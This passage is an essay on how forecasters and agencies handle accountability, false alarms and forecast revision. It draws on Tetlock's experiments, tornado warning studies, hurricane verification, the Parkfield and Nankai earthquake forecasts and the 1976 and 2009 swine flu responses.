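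Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, a freeze on nuclear weapons and university tuition fees. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a stranger, and were told that the stranger was liberal, that the stranger was conservative, or nothing about the stranger's views. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

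Trained coders rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, and 3 meant the writer recognised at least two considerations without connecting them.

| Whom the person expected to answer to | Thoughts written first | Opinions marked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
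| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position and did not know their listener's views seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. Those who knew the listener's politics, and wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, moved their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who had already marked their opinions and expected to defend them wrote the most one-sided thoughts. Marking an opinion anonymously did not have this effect, so the prospect of defending the opinion mattered as well as the commitment.

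All the averages are low, and complexity does not measure accuracy, since a one-sided view can be correct. Still, the result fits Charles Laughead's speech to Riecken on the night of Dorothy Martin's flood, because Laughead was already deeply committed when Riecken asked him for help with his own doubts.

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages self-criticism only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for an explanation, and concerned with how people reached a judgment rather than which judgment they reached. A talk to fellow believers meets hardly any of these conditions. An outside reviewer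 could meet most of them, but the group would need to appoint one before publishing its first forecast.

### Judging forecasters by method or by results

Many psychologists have concluded from such research that organisations should hold people accountable for their method, because anxiety about results makes people defensive. The Good Judgment Project tested this in its fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions. It gave them the same training and randomly divided them into three groups. It scored the first group on accuracy alone. The second received a monthly score for method. Half of that score was based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often, and half on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons. In the third group, method and accuracy counted equally.

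When the project averaged the forecasts in each group, the averages had Brier scores of 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the group judged on method. The gap was much smaller for individuals. It was close to zero on early questions and grew over the season, apparently because people judged on results could try different approaches and keep those that worked. The researchers had only one version of the method score, and a better one might have closed the gap.

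Forecasters judged on method were more persuasive than those judged on accuracy. Readers of their written reasons changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for readers of the other group's reasons. But these changes improved the readers' accuracy no more than those prompted by the other group.

### How far the results carry over to catastrophe forecasts

The tournament's questions were open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers judged on accuracy received about three new scores a month. Someone forecasting a catastrophe in the 2040s would receive no scores for decades, so a group has little choice but to judge its forecasters by method. Results from the fourth season suggest that this might produce more convincing arguments without better forecasts. The group could instead score its members on nearer events, although skill at forecasting those might not extend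 to the catastrophe.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest that a person's pattern of revisions could help identify good forecasters when the outcome is far away, as with climate change. It might, but a forecaster who knew about the test could easily pass it by making a small adjustment every month. The pattern also cannot reveal a mistaken model, since someone could revise a peak oil forecast in tiny steps for years without ever reconsidering shale.

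Even in the tournament, sudden events were hard to forecast. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered the figure as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (lower is better), about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned, and untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. The trained teams could still show that their methods worked on 84 other questions that year, but a group that forecasts a single catastrophe has no other questions to show this on.

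The volunteers also had little at stake. They received a gift certificate worth the same however accurate they were, and most were Americans answering questions about distant countries. None of them had moved house or recruited friends because of a forecast. They were better educated than most people, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Forecasts of catastrophe are often both politically charged and heavily affected by chance. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis supervised by Tetlock, reports that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on either kind of task and sometimes made them worse.

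The findings about entrenchment probably apply to groups that expect catastrophe better than the findings about accuracy do. In the 1989 experiment, people's thinking became more one-sided when they had only marked a few scales and were expecting one conversation with a stranger. Someone who has left a career because of a forecast, and defends that forecast every week to people who have done the same, is under much more of the same kind of pressure.

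## Weather warnings, false alarms and public trust

Weather forecasters also work in public, and their mistakes can kill people, yet they revise their forecasts several times a day. Like the tournament volunteers, they soon find out whether they were right. Many still worry that false alarms and changed forecasts will make the public stop listening, but the evidence is mixed.

### How forecasters learn from their record

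The US National Weather Service began adding the probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, after several years of experiments. With probabilities, forecasters can find mistakes they would miss if they forecast only "rain" or "no rain". If it rained on 90 of the 200 days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecaster should have said 45%, and can do so the next time conditions look the same.

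Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could do this reliably, meaning with good calibration. The forecasters relied on judgment, as Tetlock's overconfident political experts did. Their better calibration does not necessarily mean they were wiser, because they answered much the same question every day and learned the answer soon afterwards.

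The National Hurricane Center applies the same method to rarer and more dangerous events. After each season, its staff compare every forecast position with the storm's reconstructed path. Cangialosi and colleagues report that Atlantic track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past two decades. In 2024 the center set accuracy records at every range (Cangialosi and Martinez 2025, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). In 2025 it set none in the Atlantic, and its average 48-hour error was 53.4 nautical miles, slightly above its official goal of 52.

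The center missed its 2025 goal for Atlantic wind speeds by more, with an average 48-hour error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10. Cangialosi and colleagues blame an unusually high share of forecasts for storms that strengthened rapidly. Tetlock's experts made similar excuses, but anyone can check this one. The center's simple baseline for wind speed had errors up to 90% larger than its five-year average, so the storms were harder to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues apply the same test to the center's successes. The center set records for track accuracy in the eastern Pacific in 2025, but they point out that the baseline's errors were also smaller than usual, so the storms there were somewhat easier to predict.

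The record is incomplete because the center scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when forecasters issued the forecast and at the time it covered. The first Imelda forecast, which put the storm near Charleston, was for a disturbance that had not yet become a tropical cyclone, so the season's averages probably leave it out.

Publishing an error doesn't correct it at once. The center's seven-day forecasts of storm formation were too low at most levels of probability over 2023–25, not just in 2025. The center extended these forecasts from five days to seven only in 2023, so its staff may still be learning. The published comparisons also include rival forecasts. In 2025, the first season in which the center used AI models in its daily work, a Google DeepMind model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead.

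### Misses and false alarms

A warning, unlike a probability, is either issued or not, so forecasters have to decide how likely an event must be before they warn. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, give rough figures for American tornadoes. The Weather Service warns of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and about three in four of its warnings are false alarms. For 100 tornadoes, with no more than one warning each, that gives:

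| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 hits | 210 false alarms |
| No warning | 30 misses | Everything else |

Forecasters use two measures to summarise the table:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} = \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{210}{280} = 75\%$$

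Neither measure uses the fourth cell, because nobody can say how many tornadoes failed to happen on days without a warning.

If forecasters waited until they were surer before issuing warnings, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. The psychologist Jared LeClerc set up a simple version of this choice in a doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The thesis used 60 winter nights based on real forecasts from Washington State, and the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of them. A computer aid advised a road manager to spread salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. The last column of the table shows the total cost for a manager who always followed the advice.

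| Threshold for advising salt | Times advised | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 18 | 0 | 38 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 2 | 29 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 53% | $70,000 |

The cheapest threshold is 20%, as the cost-loss rule implies, since $1,000 is a fifth of $5,000. At that threshold, nearly two in three warnings are false alarms. Raising it to 40% removes 21 false alarms but adds nine misses, and more than half of the warnings are still false. A high false alarm ratio therefore does not prove that the forecasts are bad. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so forecasters need better forecasts to reduce both.

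Lim and colleagues note that American tornado forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, which has lowered the false alarm ratio, the detection rate and the average notice given since 2012. Some meteorologists think this saves lives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Birmingham meteorologist Spann, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in Alabama in 2011, when almost 80% of the city's warnings were false. If false alarms don't make people ignore warnings, avoiding them doesn't justify missing more tornadoes.

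### Field studies of tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. This held after allowing for how strong each tornado was, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries.

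These effects are large, and preventing deaths is a warning service's most important goal. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had stopped taking shelter. Tornadoes might be harder for both forecasters and residents to see coming in areas with many false alarms, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

In the summer of 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states and used zip codes to match each person with their county's warning record for the previous five years. The counties' false alarm ratios averaged 87%. Respondents put the frequency of false alarms in their area at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their estimates had essentially no correlation with their county's record (*r* = 0.01).

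Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds rising about 1% for each extra point on the scale. So were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice both the accurate warnings and the false alarms.

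Some of the survey's findings suggest that false alarms might do little harm. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of later warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. That delay can be dangerous, because LeClerc put the average notice for a tornado at about 13 minutes in 2004. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident named Becker told the magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

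An earlier survey by Trainor and others (2015), which Lim and colleagues discuss, covered 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. It also found no link between the actual and the perceived false alarm ratio, but people in counties with higher actual ratios were less likely to take protective action. The two surveys had similar designs but opposite results on whether people take less protective action where false alarms are more common.

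### False alarms in the laboratory

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students played a road manager. They decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads, and could win a little money by deciding well. The analysis covered 354 students. Some received advice from a decision aid set to one of four thresholds, and others received the same advice along with the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the forecast temperature.

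The students trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms. Their average rating on a six-point scale rose from 2.33 at the 10% threshold to 2.76 at the 40% threshold. But the 40% aid gave the worst advice, and anyone who always followed it would have lost the most money. A warning service that aimed only for trust could therefore leave people unprotected.

Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30%, the usual remedy for false alarms, had no reliable effect on the students' trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, it reduced the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night, with $920 the lowest possible, and they followed the advice more often. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

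In an earlier experiment by LeClerc, some students saw the probability of freezing without advice, while others saw only a temperature. When the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, those who saw the probability salted less. They apparently did not see a one-in-five chance as a reason to spend money. Combining the probability with advice worked best.

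PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) presented the results as a finding about how the public responds to storms, but the participants were students making decisions about imaginary roads. Unlike the tornado studies, the experiment can show that changing the warning threshold caused the difference in trust.

### Why the studies disagree

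The tornado studies measured deaths and the actions people remembered taking, while the experiment measured choices in a game. People also experienced false alarms differently. The students saw each outcome immediately and paid $1,000 for each unnecessary night of salt. A family that spends half an hour in a hallway loses very little, and may never learn whether a tornado formed a few miles away. Many of the people Trainor and others surveyed did not share the Weather Service's definition of a false alarm, and some counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss.

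Lim and colleagues may also have had too little variation in false alarm ratios to find an effect. Almost a third of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the five years had been a false alarm, and few lived where warnings were usually right. If trust falls mainly as the ratio rises from 40% to 70%, a survey of places that are nearly all above 70% would not show the decline. Their estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

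False alarms probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and the evidence for reducing them by warning less often is weak. The strongest evidence of harm is Simmons and Sutter's casualty count, which does not depend on anyone's memory.

### When the forecast changes

On Wednesday 12 October 2016, forecasters warned of historic and destructive winds in western Washington that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. The storm shrank and moved farther offshore, and critics across the country called the warning a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, say that the forecasters delayed the downgrade because they thought consistency would preserve trust, and that the delay may have damaged it instead.

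They tested this in three experiments, in which a total of nearly 700 students advised imaginary school districts on whether to close for snow. Each week, students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, recommended closing or staying open, and then learned how much snow had fallen. Closing was the right choice if six inches or more fell. Tuesday's forecast didn't always match Monday's, and it wasn't always right.

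Students lost some trust in forecasts that changed and more trust in forecasts that proved wrong. Across the three experiments, a changed forecast lowered trust by 0.24 to 0.61 standard deviations and a wrong one by 0.69 to 0.79. The table gives students' average trust on a six-point scale after they knew the outcome.

| Forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
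| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

The forecasters in Washington State could either change the forecast and probably be right, or leave it alone and probably be wrong. Students preferred the changed forecast in all three experiments, though the difference in the third could have been due to chance. The third was the fairest comparison, because every change and every error crossed the six-inch line. The experiments tentatively suggest that correcting a forecast reduces trust somewhat, and that leaving it uncorrected reduces trust at least as much if it turns out to be wrong.

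The students gave Tuesday's forecast far more weight than Monday's when estimating the snowfall. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they recommended closing 23% of the time if Monday's had been different and 9% of the time if it had been the same. They apparently took a changed forecast as a sign that the weather was uncertain, and responded with more caution.

The changes were only an inch or two of snow, and a group that halves its estimate of a disaster needs more patience from the public. Burgeno and Joslyn also warn that people may tolerate changes in a forecast better than changes in instructions. They cite interviews suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina led some African American residents of New Orleans to take the storm less seriously and stay. This is another reason to keep the forecast separate from the plan.

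### What makes revision routine

Weather forecasters get feedback within days, and often by the next morning. Open-mindedness cannot replace this feedback, because a forecaster has to count outcomes to discover that events given a 30% chance happen 45% of the time.

Weather forecasters issue new forecasts on a fixed schedule, which also makes revision easier because nobody has to decide first whether the earlier forecast is still good enough. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was very hard to predict at first because computer models disagreed widely. By 24 October, three days after its first advisory on the storm, the National Hurricane Center had issued thirteen. Its forecast four days before landfall had a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency.

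Finally, the center is judged on its average error over all the storms in a season, which is what its official goals measure. In 2025 it issued 240 Atlantic forecasts, and their average track error was below the five-year mean despite Imelda. A forecaster judged this way can admit to a bad forecast for one storm without risking a career.

Seasonal forecasters get much less feedback. Researchers at Colorado State University predict how active each Atlantic hurricane season will be, so they see only one outcome a year. For 2025, they first forecast a score of 165 on an index of overall activity, where the long-run average is 135, and later lowered the forecast to 145. The actual score was 141, and they published a comparison of their forecasts with the result.

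Someone who forecasts a disaster that can happen only once can also hold regular reviews, but without new evidence each review may simply repeat the last number. That forecaster has no series of past outcomes to learn from, and no other forecasts that season to soften people's judgment of this one. In the snow experiments, students trusted changed forecasts less than unchanged ones even before they knew how much snow had fallen, by 0.14 to 0.32 points on the six-point scale. This suggests that the forecaster of a once-only disaster loses a little trust as soon as the forecast changes, and may never get to show that the change was right, whereas a weather forecaster who revises correctly earns some credit when the storm turns out to sea.

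## Agencies that prepared for disasters that did not come as expected

Unlike the National Hurricane Center, agencies that prepare for a great earthquake, a pandemic or a worldwide computer failure usually face a single event, and they may spend years and large budgets on a forecast before anyone can test it. Many have decided in advance what would set off an alarm, but fewer have decided what would make them stop preparing or who could make that decision.

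### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh, seismologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS), argued that strain built up steadily on one patch of the fault, which broke in much the same way each time. They predicted the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side, and expected it before 1993.

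The 1934 earthquake came a decade too early to fit the pattern. Bakun and Lindh supposed that a smaller shock had triggered it early, and they left it out of the calculation. The predicted range was so narrow because the other five dates lie almost on a straight line. If we treat all five gaps between earthquakes as draws from a bell curve, the central date is still 1988, but the 95% range is about 22 years either side. That range includes 2004, when the earthquake came, but few governments would pay for instruments based on a forecast that runs from 1966 to 2010.

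Bakun and Lindh's model of the earthquakes at Parkfield, California, allowed an earthquake to come early but never late, so it would be refuted if 1993 passed without one. They also warned in a note that the 95% figure meant very little because they had so few data. A different method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, and a calculation that assumed earthquakes came at random gave 31%. The message to the public was simpler. According to the USGS, its director announced a 90% probability in April 1985, and California mailed a brochure about the prediction to more than 122,000 households.

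Suppose someone in 1985 had found the 95%, 67% and 31% calculations equally credible. The calculations implied probabilities of 5%, 33% and 69% for a quiet window, so by Bayes' rule that person should have given them credences of about 5%, 31% and 64% after the window closed. The quiet years were strong evidence against the regular cycle and mild evidence for random timing.

Scientists installed more than 20 networks of instruments at Parkfield and decided in advance what would trigger public alerts. At the highest alert level, A, the USGS put the chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours at 37%, so even if that estimate was accurate, 63% of these alerts would be false alarms. The first level-A alert came in October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake. State officials warned local governments within an hour, and three days later they held a news conference with the scientists to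 announce that the alert had ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Swarm of Quakes Triggers Alert in Central State* reported a second level-A alert in November 1993, after the prediction had expired.

In mid-1992, when the predicted Parkfield earthquake still had not come, the federal council that had endorsed the prediction appointed a working group to evaluate it. Most of the members came from universities and agencies other than the USGS. The group was asked to consider what it would mean if 1992 ended without the earthquake, so the review did not depend on anyone at the USGS volunteering that something had gone wrong. In the 1994 USGS report *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, the group concluded that the model was too simple and that the forecasters should have included the probability that it was wrong. The group now cited a chance of about 10% a year for the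 earthquake.

The group still found it hard to give up the idea that the earthquake was close. In a draft of USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the members expected it within "a few years". They changed this to "a decade or so" in the final version, which better fits the new estimate of 10% a year. They recommended continuing the experiment, partly because closing it would save only about $600,000 a year, and criticised the lack of regular outside review since 1985. Their summary did not specify how many quiet years would count against the new estimate.

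The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost twelve years after the prediction's deadline. A constant 10% chance each year after the deadline would have given a 71% chance of an earthquake by then. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and injured nobody, and the instruments recorded no warning signs. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, called it the best-recorded earthquake to date. The instruments were useful even though the prediction failed, because they would have recorded the earthquake whenever it came.

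Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, rejected the defence that the prediction was right but late. They argued that the earthquake also differed in character from the prediction, and that a simple baseline would have led people to expect one like the 2004 earthquake. Bakun did not use the defence either. He and his co-authors concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. The USGS is now preparing for another Parkfield earthquake, and Hearn (2026), in *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake*, gives past intervals of 12 to 38 years but no date for the next one.

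### Japan's law for a predicted earthquake

In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a junior researcher at the University of Tokyo, warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike the Tokai region, around Shizuoka. Two years later Japan passed a law on how to respond if such an earthquake was predicted. According to the official outline from Japanese Law Translation, the Japan Meteorological Agency watches strain gauges and other instruments for abnormal movement, and its head reports any prediction to the prime minister. After a cabinet meeting, the prime minister declares an alert, and hospitals, department stores and railways carry out their existing emergency plans. Geller, a seismologist and long-standing critic of the system, says the alert would have meant an earthquake within three days.

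The law gave a detailed procedure for raising the alarm, but the system had no comparable test for deciding that prediction did not work. The government never used the procedure, as a critical article in The Japan Times (2017) noted. The lack of an alarm could mean that no earthquake was near, or that one was near but would give no detectable sign. People could find out only when the earthquake came, with or without a warning. The absence of any sign before the magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield in 2004 was evidence against prediction, but it was not decisive, since a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about a thousand times as much energy and might give more warning.

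In August 2017, a Japanese government committee concluded that the time, place and size of a Nankai Trough earthquake were difficult to predict with high certainty (Kamaya, 2019, *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*). The government replaced the prediction system, which the meteorological agency had run for forty years, with notices issued when the chance of a great earthquake was higher than usual.

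Shizuoka Prefecture's other preparations were easier to defend. Osaki reports in *Despite risk from the 'Big One'* that the prefecture spent ¥2.4 trillion between 1979 and 2017, partly on schools and hospitals. A stronger school helps protect children in an earthquake whether or not there is three days' notice. But a forecast that singles out one region may mislead people elsewhere. The critic in The Japan Times argued that scientists could not say Tokai was at greater risk than other parts of Japan.

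### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Tokai region lies at the eastern end of the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast where earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 have occurred roughly every 100 to 150 years. The most recent came in the 1940s. Since 2013 a government committee has published the probability of another within 30 years. The figures up to January 2025 come from Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025), and the last row comes from the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025).

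| Date of estimate | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 60–70% |
| 2014 | 70% |
| 2018 | 70–80% |
| January 2025 | about 80% |
| September 2025 | 60–90% or higher, with 20–50% beside it |

The committee recalculates its forecast every January. Its *time-predictable model* assumes that strain builds up at a steady rate and that the fault breaks when the strain reaches a fixed limit, so a larger slip means a longer wait for the next earthquake. Each quiet year brings the strain closer to the limit and raises the forecast, whereas quiet years lowered the forecast of the geologist with the doubtful slope. Either response can be right, depending on the hazard. But under the committee's model, quiet years within the expected interval could not lower the forecast, so any reason to lower it had to come from doubts about the model.

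Harris and Arrowsmith had already reported in 2006 that the time-predictable model had not worked at Parkfield. At Nankai the committee estimated past slips from how far the ground had risen at one port, Murotsu, in three earthquakes since 1700. Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports that critics called the old records ambiguous and suspected that construction had altered the ground. Minutes described by The Japan Times (2020) show that in 2012 and 2013 seismologists advising the government called the high figure "unscientific" and asked it to publish a low one too. The committee published only the high figure.

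The committee finally published both figures in September 2025. Nothing had changed along the trough, but the committee had widened the original range to allow for errors in the port data. It had also added a second calculation using its model for other earthquakes in Japan, which does not use the port data. Its members said they could not judge either model scientifically superior, but they recommended emphasising the higher figure, on the principle of acting when in doubt.

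That principle justifies strengthening buildings, but using it to prefer one probability resembles the "right mistake" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts. The committee did put the lower figure beside the higher one, so readers can now see the preference and disagree with it. JST's article assures them that 20–50% still falls in the highest of three danger ranks, but that rank starts at 26%, so the bottom of the range falls below it.

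Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka city, told Tokyo Weekender that the two figures were extremely confusing, and the mayor of Tokoname feared that the wider range could weaken preparations. Their complaints are reasonable if towns justify each project by the headline number. A town that had already worked out that an evacuation tower was worth building at a 20% probability would have had much less to explain when the forecast changed.

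### An advisory with an end date

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, at the western edge of the Nankai zone. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen explain that Japan's government had already decided to issue a warning after any earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more inside the zone. A 2018 report had described how officials, companies and residents should respond. The meteorological agency issued the country's first "megaquake advisory" that day.

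According to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*, the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the next week at about one in several hundred. The official estimate of 70–80% over 30 years, spread evenly, is roughly one in a thousand for an ordinary week, so the danger had risen severalfold but was still small. The advisory ended a week later, at 5 p.m. on 15 August. Yamaguchi (2024) reported widespread confusion in *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?*, and a beach in Miyazaki stood empty after officials banned swimming.

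No great earthquake followed. Hirata's estimate of one in several hundred had implied a more than 99 percent chance of that outcome, so the quiet week did not contradict it and no official had to retract a prediction. But one advisory is not enough to test the estimate, so seismologists have to check such figures against worldwide records of what followed earlier earthquakes.

### Testing earthquake forecasts from outside

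Some seismologists have tried to build checks into forecasting from the start. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network founded in the 2000s, asks forecasters to submit their models to testing centres. The centres fix the region, magnitudes and period in advance, then compare the forecasts with later earthquakes. Once a test has begun, forecasters cannot exclude an earthquake that does not fit their model, the way Bakun and Lindh excluded the 1934 Parkfield earthquake.

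An earlier Californian project compared several forecasts of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above for the years 2006 to 2010. There were 31 such earthquakes, enough to rank the forecasts. The best came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, who assumed mainly that larger earthquakes would occur where small ones had been frequent. Kagan and Jackson had also criticised the Parkfield prediction, and in this project they submitted their own forecast to the same scrutiny.

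Magnitude 9 earthquakes in the Nankai Trough are too rare for any testing centre to score a forecast of them. Testing centres can still show that a general idea, such as that faults rupture in regular cycles, gives poor forecasts in places with enough earthquakes to test it.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January and February 1976, a flu outbreak struck soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later co-wrote the official inquiry, told WNYC Studios that the virus was of the type then thought to have caused the 1918–19 pandemic. Health officials feared that it would return in the autumn and kill on a similar scale. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population.

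The virus never spread beyond the base. Vaccinations began on 1 October anyway and reached more than 40 million people. In December the government suspended them after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Joseph Califano became secretary of health, education and welfare the next month, and within two weeks had to decide whether to release the remaining vaccine. He commissioned the inquiry that Neustadt and Fineberg published in 1978 as *The Swine Flu Affair*.

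Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government about vaccines, had asked David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), what would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg generalized this into *Alexander's question*: which evidence, about what and by when, would make us abandon the course we now propose, and what would we do instead? Officials have to set this test in advance. The last part matters as much as the rest, because officials who learn that their plan is wrong need another one ready.

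In March 1976, nobody specified what evidence would lead them to store the swine flu vaccine and watch for cases instead of vaccinating the public. They could have agreed to do so if no one outside Fort Dix had caught the virus by September. Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. But he was a mild man who did not press the point, and other members later remembered only vaguely that he had mentioned stockpiling.

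The plan also left no natural moment to reconsider. According to *Case Study of Swine Flu 1976*, the critical mistake was to make a single go or no-go decision on both producing the vaccine and giving it to people. Officials had to order the vaccine in spring because manufacturers needed months to grow the virus in hens' eggs, but they could have made the other decisions later.

| Decision | When it was needed | What might have changed it |
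|---|---|---|
| Make the vaccine | March | Evidence that the virus was harmless or already gone |
| Start vaccinating | October | No spread during the summer, or poor results in vaccine trials |
| Continue vaccinating | Throughout the programme | Illness among people who had received the vaccine |

On its own, the first decision would have committed the government to little more than spending money. Combining the two decisions meant that the urgency of the first carried over to the second. It also meant that changing course in October would have looked like a reversal by the president, who had announced the whole programme on television in an election year.

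A serious argument against stockpiling was that waiting for an outbreak might have been too late for many people, because flu can cross a country in weeks, and distributing a vaccine and developing immunity also take weeks. Sencer still defended the programme thirty years later, writing with his former colleague Donald Millar that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. The argument supports vaccinating early if officials estimate that a pandemic is likely enough, but it does not justify leaving that estimate unchanged after seven months without a case.

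That effect was hard to discuss because officials had not stated a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg preferred that experts split the issue into parts and put a number on each, since two people with different numbers would have to explain their reasons. They doubted that doctors would do this, so they offered Alexander's question as the closest substitute. Some of the scientists did estimate the chance and severity of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper.

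### The 2009 pandemic

A new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009 and, unlike the 1976 virus, spread around the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June. The United States had apparently learned from 1976. It ordered vaccine ingredients in May but postponed the decision to vaccinate. Gerwin (2012) finds in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* that the government's messages still did not match public perceptions of the vaccine, even though officials had paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg.

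The illness was milder for most people than planners had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. In an article described by Inside Story, the Canadian doctors Richard Schabas and Neil Rau blamed rigid adherence to existing plans. They also objected that WHO had removed the requirement of widespread severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new definition.

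Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's response and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had improperly influenced the organisation. But it criticised WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, lacking a consistent measure of severity, and keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the crisis.

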